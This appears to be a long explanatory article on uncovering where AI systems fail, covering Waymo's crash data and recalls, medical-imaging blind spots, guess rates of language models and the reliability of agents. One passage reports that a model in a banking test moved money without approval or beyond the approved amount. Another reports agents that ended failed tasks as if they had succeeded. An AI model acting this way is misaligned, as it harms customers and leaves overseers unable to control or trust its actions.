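No robotaxi company besides Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a similar comparison. The IIHS researchers found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in 2023, but couldn't calculate its crash rate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require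 every company to report its miles by month, location and type of operation.

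## The conditions in which driverless cars still fail

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, but the reduction varies by type of crash. It is 96% for crashes at intersections and only 48% for rear-end crashes. The crash counts also exclude most of the failures behind five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, because the cars usually didn't hit anything. They drove past stopped school buses, continued into flood water, entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police officers.

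### Results by crash type

Waymo sorts its crashes by type and compares each count with the number human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. These are the injury crashes through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Human baseline | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
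| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. For crashes in which an air bag inflated, the difference between Waymo and the human baseline is not significant for two types, head-on crashes (9 against 13) and secondary crashes (19 against 30), because the counts are too small to rule out chance. Waymo does not do worse than the baseline in any of the crash types listed.

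The reductions are largest for crashes that usually require a mistake by the car itself, such as leaving the road, and smallest for those where another vehicle can hit a car that is driving properly. A robotaxi can do little about a driver who crosses the centre line or runs into it at a red light. In the IIHS study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind far more often than Waymo's cars hit them, which supports this explanation for rear-end crashes.

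Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the human baseline. Waymo's share is high mainly because other types of crashes have fallen so much.

A table like this can show a weakness only if the weakness produces a particular type of crash. It has no row for work zones, school buses or heavy rain, so a crash in any of those conditions would be counted only by type, such as rear-end or pedestrian.

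Recall reports provide some information about why driverless cars fail. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to NHTSA and remedy it. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so its recalls consist of software updates and new limits on where the cars drive. Most of what outsiders know about the causes of these defects comes from the reports Waymo writes itself.

### Stopped school buses

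In most of the United States, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In 2025 a Waymo car in Georgia with nobody at the wheel drove around a bus stopped this way. According to NHTSA, the car passed the arm that swings out in front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and then the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

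NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes stopped waiting for school buses and drove on. The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

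Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company corrected the software in all its cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, or roughly 17 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. That is too few miles to change Waymo's combined results much, even if the fault had caused a few crashes.

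Waymo said a software update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped, citing a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin.

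Some of the cars in the November incidents might still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, is examining incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after every car had the new software. In November 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that NHTSA was also looking into whether the recall had worked.

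Waymo's comparison with people may still be correct. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board reviewed figures on how often they do. The recall report doesn't give those figures or Waymo's own rate. A fair test would compare the share of stopped buses they encountered that Waymo's cars and human drivers each passed illegally. The January incidents suggest that the August release was not the whole problem, or that the correction was incomplete.

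### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed, but kept going. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, which can lead to a loss of control if the car enters deep water.

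The sensors supplied the information the car needed, but its software selected the wrong response. More training in recognising floods would therefore not necessarily have helped.

Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, although the report describes only one incident. All of them had the same software fault, so one incident was good evidence about the whole fleet.

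The restriction was an interim remedy. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to amend its report once it was ready. Until then, the restriction makes the cars safer only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood. A blocked drain or a burst pipe could flood a road that Waymo's weather controls treat as safe.

### Freeway construction zones

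Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's freeways without paying passengers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in Phoenix, in which Waymo cars drove past signs marking a closed ramp and entered lanes closed for planned construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

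On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said that in some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in some it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

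The problem came back in the autumn. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo reported eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The three-car incident near Burlingame took place on 5 November.

The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a *traffic break* on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, weaving their patrol cars slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of it to make it slow down. The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

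These numbers don't show whether the June update reduced the failure rate, because the number of closures the cars met in each period is not public. There were 13 reported entries in April and May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October, but if Waymo was driving many more freeway miles by October, the rate per closure could have fallen a lot. The later incidents show that the update had not removed the problem, even though Waymo had judged the cars ready to return.

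### California's freeway order

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The order became public six days later. It restricts both the permit that lets Waymo carry passengers and the one that lets it test without a driver, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order does not affect Waymo's service on city streets.

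To explain the order against Waymo, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where there are workers and equipment, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). He told KQED that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. The attempt to pass the traffic break also contributed to the decision.

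Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". But the company suspended driverless freeway trips in its three other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars can still use freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with the company's own reports of 13 entries in the spring and 11 incidents in the autumn. It fits the traffic break better, although the cars had other trouble with police instructions.

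The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and that it has given no timetable. The word "reliably" is vague. A person who drives into one closure in ten thousand might count as reliable, but a large fleet with the same failure rate could still drive into one every few weeks.

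On 20 November Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It has no lasting technical fix yet, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

The order matches the evidence fairly well. Waymo's record on city streets is strong and based on very many miles, while its freeway record includes a serious fault that two rounds of corrections had not fixed. The drawback is that some passengers will travel the same freeways with a human driver instead, and nobody has published data showing whether Waymo's cars were more or less dangerous there overall than human drivers.

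### Police hand signals

Waymo issued a second recall on 20 November, for a fault at intersections where an officer is directing traffic. The Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) summarised NHTSA's notice in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026). A car that had correctly stopped for an officer's hand signal could move off again and enter the intersection without permission. The recall covers the same 4,488 cars, with software from before an update on 17 September 2026, so Waymo had released a correction about two months before it announced the recall.

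Officers direct traffic mainly when the normal rules don't apply, for example after a crash or when the traffic lights have failed. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that drivers then have to disregard the posted rules and do what the officer tells them.

In all four of these rare conditions, at least some of the failures happened after the car had begun to respond correctly, or because its software prioritised the wrong hazard. At a school bus and in front of an officer, the cars stopped correctly but then moved off too early. At the flooded road, the car slowed but didn't stop. In some of the construction zones, the software prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of the closed lane. Better sensors would not fix these mistakes. Waymo's descriptions are brief, though, and it attributes some of the construction-zone incidents to a failure to recognise the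 zone.

### Why crash rates did not show these failures

Waymo's headline comparison could not have detected the construction-zone problem, because it covers only surface streets. Including freeways would not have helped, because the 11 incidents in the autumn caused no collisions and would have added only miles to the comparison. The school bus incidents did happen on surface streets, but they caused no collisions either.

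People found these failures in other ways. Police wrote citations, a school district kept a list, drivers posted videos, and Waymo's own staff monitored the fleet.

A failure may matter less if nobody gets hurt. Waymo points out in the school bus report that the sensors and software that avoid collisions kept working while its cars drove past the buses. On city streets, Waymo has had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human baseline. A car that wrongly enters a work zone may therefore still avoid the workers in it.

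The safeguard is weaker at freeway speeds, because a car at 65 mph needs almost seven times the stopping distance it needs at 25 mph. Road workers behind a line of cones also don't expect traffic to come through. About two dozen entries without a reported injury are too few to show that the next two dozen would also cause no injuries.

Neither side has shown how often human drivers make the same mistakes. People also drive into work zones and past school buses, and sometimes kill someone. The regulators haven't claimed that Waymo's cars do so more often than people. The DMV objects that the cars kept making the same dangerous mistake after Waymo had said it was corrected, and that objection doesn't depend on how often people make it.

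### Dusk, turns and missing miles

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared records of 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated group included both cars with driver assistance and cars designed to drive themselves. The self-driving cars had lower odds of a crash than human drivers in most of the situations studied, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high in turns.

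Those two figures are easy to misread as risk per mile. The study had crashes but no mileage for each condition. In its simplest form, a comparison of this kind calculates:

odds ratio = (automated crashes at dusk ÷ automated crashes in other light) / (human crashes at dusk ÷ human crashes in other light)

Since crashes are miles multiplied by the crash rate, the odds ratio is the product of two separate ratios:

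mileage ratio = (automated miles at dusk ÷ automated miles in other light) / (human miles at dusk ÷ human miles in other light)

rate ratio = (automated rate at dusk ÷ automated rate in other light) / (human rate at dusk ÷ human rate in other light)

Crash records alone can't show whether automated cars handle dawn and dusk worse than people do or just do more of their driving then. Suppose that people do 4% of their driving at dawn and dusk and automated cars do 18%. The ratio of dawn-and-dusk miles to other miles would then be about 5.3 times as high for automated cars, enough to produce the whole result even if the light made no difference to either. Companies choose when to send out their test cars, so a difference in schedules is quite possible, but the crash counts don't show that it was this large.

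Even if the mileage ratio were exactly 1, the result would mean that dusk raises the crash rate of automated cars 5.25 times as much as it raises the human rate, not that automated cars crash 5.25 times as often as people at dusk. If they had a fifth of the human rate in other light, they would have about the same rate as people at dusk (0.2 × 5.25 = 1.05). By the same calculation, they would still be much safer than people in turns, with about 40% of the human rate (0.2 × 1.98 = 0.40).

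The studies of anti-lock brakes also lacked mileage, but they compared cars of the same models, whose owners probably drove in similar places and at similar times. The mileage ratio was therefore likely to be close to 1. Test fleets and private cars offer no such reassurance. (The method of Abdel-Aty and Ding is more elaborate than the formula, because it matches crashes on some characteristics and adjusts for others. That helps with the characteristics it includes, but it can't supply the missing miles.)

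The study is also dated, because its crashes happened before Waymo's cars drove most of their driverless miles, and the software has changed many times since. It is still a reason to examine dusk and turns more closely, preferably with mileage data broken down by hour and manoeuvre, which companies could extract from their own records.

### Teslas in poor visibility

Sun glare, fog and airborne dust can also make it hard for a car's system to detect the road, as dusk can. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which, like Autopilot, a person has to supervise. The agency had identified four crashes in these conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian. It wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor and respond appropriately.

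These crashes are not directly comparable with Waymo's. When a supervised car crashes, the driver has usually also failed to prevent it, so the crash rate reflects the system and the driver together. In clear weather, an attentive driver can correct the system's mistakes, so many of them may not appear in the crash rate. In glare or fog, when the system most needs a backup, the driver may see no better than the cameras and so be less able to correct it.

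Four crashes are enough to justify an inquiry, but estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many miles Teslas drive in poor visibility with the system on. Drivers may choose not to use the system in fog, which would reduce the number of crashes without making the system any safer in those conditions.

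## Failing groups inside the accuracy scores of medical and language models

Crash files record the light, the road surface and the type of collision, so researchers can split the results by these conditions even when nobody has counted the miles. Test sets for medical AI often record much less detail. An X-ray may have the label "collapsed lung" but no record of how far the lung had collapsed or whether anyone had treated it. A model can then do badly on one kind of patient without this appearing in any published result. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem *hidden stratification*. A single label covers several distinct groups of cases that nobody has marked separately, and the model does much worse on some of them.

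### The chest drain as a shortcut

Their most worrying example was collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The condition can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

The model was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. It reproduced a system that its developers had compared with practising radiologists in 2018. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then marked which patients with a collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

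| Patients with a collapsed lung | Share of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's alarms were also correct less often for patients without a drain (60%) than for patients with one (90%).

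(The three scores don't quite fit together. If the model had to distinguish both groups from the same set of other patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the gap between the two groups is far larger.)

Training adjusts a neural network to make its outputs match the labels, so the network can learn to use any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the disease. Most of the collapsed lungs in this collection had already been treated with a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network can therefore score well partly by detecting the drain. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare this to a model labeling any dog-like animal in snow a wolf.

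The shortcut doesn't help with a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department, because nobody has put in a drain yet. A hospital would want the model to find these patients, but they had only a fifth of the weight in the average. The rest went to patients whose doctors already knew about the collapsed lung.

The model did worst on the untreated patients, but the scores don't prove that the drain alone caused the gap. Doctors may leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see. Erasing the drains from the images and running the model again would help separate the two explanations.

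A model can also do badly on a group without relying on a shortcut. In the same study, a model for hip fractures caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had marked as subtle and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. Fractures in these groups are rare or hard to see. People miss subtle fractures more often too, so the figures don't show that the model did worse than a radiologist. They also depend on very few cases, since the model missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures.

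Splitting results by attributes that hospitals record, such as age and sex, would not have revealed the chest drain problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says this is still the standard approach, but that it misses failures caused by image properties that nobody records. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, and the shortcuts that cause them include marks left by a particular hospital's equipment. Some researchers have therefore built algorithms that search for failing groups without any labels.

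### Missed disease by age and sex

Comparing results by recorded attributes does reveal some failures. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied *under-diagnosis*, in which a model labels a sick person healthy. Across three large X-ray collections and a fourth drawn from several sources, models consistently under-diagnosed patients from groups that medicine has historically served badly, such as female patients, Black patients and poor patients.

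Newer models trained on images and text together have a similar problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of around 20% in under-diagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Both groups numbered more than 25,000, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The groups with more under-diagnosis tended to have less *over-diagnosis*, in which the model reports disease in a healthy person. One possible cause is that the model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives generally lower scores to some groups. With a single cutoff for everyone, a group with lower scores will have more missed disease and fewer false alarms. A separate cutoff for each group could even out these errors. It would not have fixed the chest drain problem, because the model was worse at ranking the patients without drains, and changing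 the cutoff does not change the ranking.

### A mammography trial with better results overall

These studies tested models on stored images. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial has since tested AI in Sweden's national breast screening programme by randomly assigning women to have their mammograms read with or without it.

In the trial's standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the other arm, in which software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions, so the trial measured radiologists working with AI rather than the software alone.

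*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for the first 80,033 women, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a later detection rate:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled for more tests, first analysis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, first analysis | 1.5% | 1.5% |
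| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant in the first analysis (P = .052). In the later analysis, detection was 29% higher, radiologists had 44% less reading work, and false positives did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A better check is the number of *interval cancers*, cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. Some grew after the screening, and others were already there but the readers missed them. The AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers. The reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, rose by 6.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant.

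The results by cancer type are also reassuring, but limited. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early probably helped. But interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and a failure confined to one aggressive type could easily go unnoticed in the total.

High breast density is the most obvious condition in which a mammogram might fail. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* explains that dense tissue can hide a tumour, and that women with the densest breasts have about four times the cancer risk of those with the least dense. In the trial, the software could have made this worse by giving low scores to tumours in dense tissue, because a second radiologist would then not have read those mammograms.

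Even this large trial provides little information about such a group, as a rough calculation shows. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts interval cancers at around 30% of all cancers in screened women. If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that implies about 2 interval cancers per 1,000, or about 85 in an arm of 40,000. If a fifth of these, 17, are in women with extremely dense breasts, the AI arm would need about 32 such cancers, nearly twice as many, before the difference was clearly more than chance. The trial would probably not detect a 50% increase in that group, though such an increase would be serious for the women in it. The same applies to a narrow age band or a rare type of tumour.

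### Tasks with checkable answers and tasks without

An obvious way to split language models' results is by kind of task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, compares models with skilled people doing the same work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

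Models did worse on tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, as in mathematics and coding, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

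The result for test design is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's researchers would call a colleague's proposal useful. The result for philosophical arguments includes a human comparison, so it is stronger evidence that models can do better than people on one kind of intellectual work and worse on another.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Models also differ in how often they answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. A test that reports only accuracy scores both as failures, but a wrong answer is usually much worse for a person relying on it.

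The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses on, out of those it doesn't answer correctly:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

This is a conditional failure rate, and the condition is that the model doesn't produce the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. (The models did not all run at the same effort setting, so small differences mean little.)

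GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of these questions correctly, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its high guess rate.

Suppose that two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. One has the lowest guess rate above and the other the highest:

| | Model with 4% guess rate | Model with 59% guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
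| Wrong answers | 16 | 236 |
| Questions declined | 384 | 164 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 60% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 2.6% | 28.2% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but someone who acts on their answers will be misled by one about once in 38 answers and by the other more than once in four.

Higher accuracy can make up for frequent guessing, but it has to be much higher. A model with accuracy *a* and guess rate *g* gives wrong answers to a share (1 − *a*) × *g* of all questions. For the cautious model above, this is 0.40 × 0.04 = 1.6%. A model with a guess rate of 59% would need an accuracy of more than 97% to match that.

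A model that keeps its guess rate low by declining whenever it is slightly unsure will also withhold some answers that would have been right, which lowers its accuracy. A higher guess rate may be better for brainstorming, or when the user checks everything anyway.

The guess rate is itself an average, so it would not show whether a model declined sensibly on obscure football results but guessed freely about drug doses. A user who could tell which questions the model would get wrong wouldn't need the model to answer them, so users can avoid the failure only if the model detects that it lacks the answer and declines to give one.

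### Succeeding every time

Language models are less predictable than self-driving cars. A car that handles a junction correctly will usually do so again the next day, unless the traffic or the software has changed. But a language model working as an *agent*, carrying out a task in several steps with software tools, may succeed one day and fail the next with the same instructions.

An average success rate can't show this. Suppose that two agents each succeed on 60% of all attempts. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and never the rest. The other has a 60% chance on every attempt at every task. If each tries every task eight times:

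| | Same tasks every time | 60% chance on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in eight | 60% | 99.9% |
| Eight successes in eight | 60% | 1.7% |

The last figure is 0.6 to the eighth power. The relevant row depends on the work. If a person can check several attempts and keep the best, one success is enough. A company that processes thousands of similar refunds without checking them needs the agent to succeed every time.

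The first agent is also easier to manage, because someone can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people. The second agent's failures are not tied to any type of task, so splitting its results by task would not show where it is likely to fail.

Researchers estimate these rates by running each task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual formulas for any smaller number of attempts, *k*:

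all *k* succeed = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

at least one of *k* succeeds = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent succeeds on 6 of 8 attempts, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 15/28, or 54%, and the chance that at least one does is 27/28, or 96%. Researchers average these estimates over the tasks. The formulas assume that every attempt starts fresh, which may not hold in a real business, where a botched refund stays in the database.

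In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and office support, and ran each task 20 times. In each run, the model talked to a simulated customer or employee and used simulated company software. It passed only if the final records were exactly right, with nothing missing and no extra changes.

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on 50 banking tasks, eight times each. Half of the tasks were single assignments, and the other half involved a simulated bank employee who could supply information and change the instructions. The banking figures below are for the single assignments.

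| Study | Model | Average success | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Rupawalla, 8 attempts | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts for nearly half of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so for fewer than a fifth. About 80% of GPT-6 Astra's successes were on tasks that it never failed (46.9 / 58.3), compared with 31% of Kimi-K3's. GPT-6 Astra is closer to the first agent in the invented example, and Kimi-K3 is closer to the second.

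Many of the failures would be hard for a user to spot. Li and colleagues found that agents often ended a failed attempt normally, after making changes that were individually valid but didn't complete the task.

In the banking study, Gemini 4 Argon completed no single-assignment task all eight times, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed six that consistently, although their averages were close. These results are rough because they come from only 25 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon also had the lowest guess rate of the models above, at 4%, so a model can be very good at admitting when it doesn't know a fact and still be inconsistent at carrying out work.

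Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 had the same average success, 36.5%, on the banking tasks with a simulated employee, but their failures differed in how dangerous they were. Rupawalla checked nine of those tasks in which the agent had to get approval before moving money. Gemini broke the approval rule in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it went ahead with the action, and Grok in none of its 67. In 12 of its 17 violations, Gemini acted without prior approval, and in the other five it exceeded the approved amount.

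All the models had some failures in common. In one task, the bank charged processing fees on returned payments. The agents calculated credits with the fees already deducted, then charged the fees again, which took money from a simulated customer. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts, and in at least five of eight with every model, although the models came from four different companies. Kim and colleagues also found, in their study of 71 language models, that different models tended to choose the same wrong answers.

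Few human clerks would complete every one of these tasks correctly eight times in a row. These results compare models only with each other, so they don't show that an agent is less reliable than the person it might replace.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two standard tests of agents. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. Many models also remained sensitive to the wording of a request, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" and fail on "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect.

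They also asked each agent after every task how confident it was. On one of the two tests, which involves open-ended web research, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate but not noticeably better at telling which tasks they had failed, and some of the most recent models were worse at it.

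## How to find the conditions in which a system fails

If an AI agent can't detect which tasks it has failed, people have to identify them. Engineers have four main ways to look for the conditions in which a system fails before it does harm. They can list conditions in advance, search test results by recorded features, use a computer to group unlabelled test cases, or use a learning algorithm to search for crashes in a simulator. Some failures still appear only in ordinary use.

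### Listing conditions in advance

The most direct approach is for experts to list the circumstances a system might meet. For automated driving, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes test scenarios built from weather, lighting, road conditions, driver behaviour and the system's limits. Engineers combine these into specific cases, such as a turn at dusk on a wet road with a cyclist crossing, and decide what counts as a pass.

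The international standard ISO 21448 provides a structure for finding the conditions in which cars behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. Koopman and Widen explain that the cause may be an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation, and that the standard calls the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. Low sun that blinds a camera would be one.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they make the system behave dangerously. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the aim is to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. For Waymo's cars, flooding on faster roads was presumably in that group until the incident that led to the flood recall. Now that the scenario is known, a lasting repair would make it safe.

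Engineers evaluate known scenarios individually and use statistical testing for unknown ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the standard's diagrams of these two groups show the number of scenarios, not their risk. A team could address a hundred rare scenarios and still leave most of the risk in a common one. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't set numerical limits.

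A list also grows quickly. Ten features with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, so engineers can test only a sample. The bigger weakness is that a list includes only the features someone thought of. It could cover pedestrians at every level of light and still omit the reflective strips that kept two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests from braking.

### Searching by recorded features

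If test cases already have labels, a computer can try combinations that nobody thought to check. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present a program for this called Slice Finder. A *slice* is a subset of test cases that share one or more features, such as "night" or "night and wet road". The program needs a model, a set of cases with correct answers, and the recorded features of each case. Its main search works as follows:

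1. It forms a slice for each value of each feature.
2. It compares the model's average loss in the slice with its average loss on all other cases. The loss is a score that rises when the model is wrong, especially if it was confident.
3. It reports the slice if the difference is both large and unlikely to be due to chance.
4. It adds another feature to the slices that didn't qualify and repeats the process until it has found as many slices as the user wants.

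The program measures the size of the difference relative to how much the losses vary:

effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A model that always gave a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

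| Group | People | Average loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
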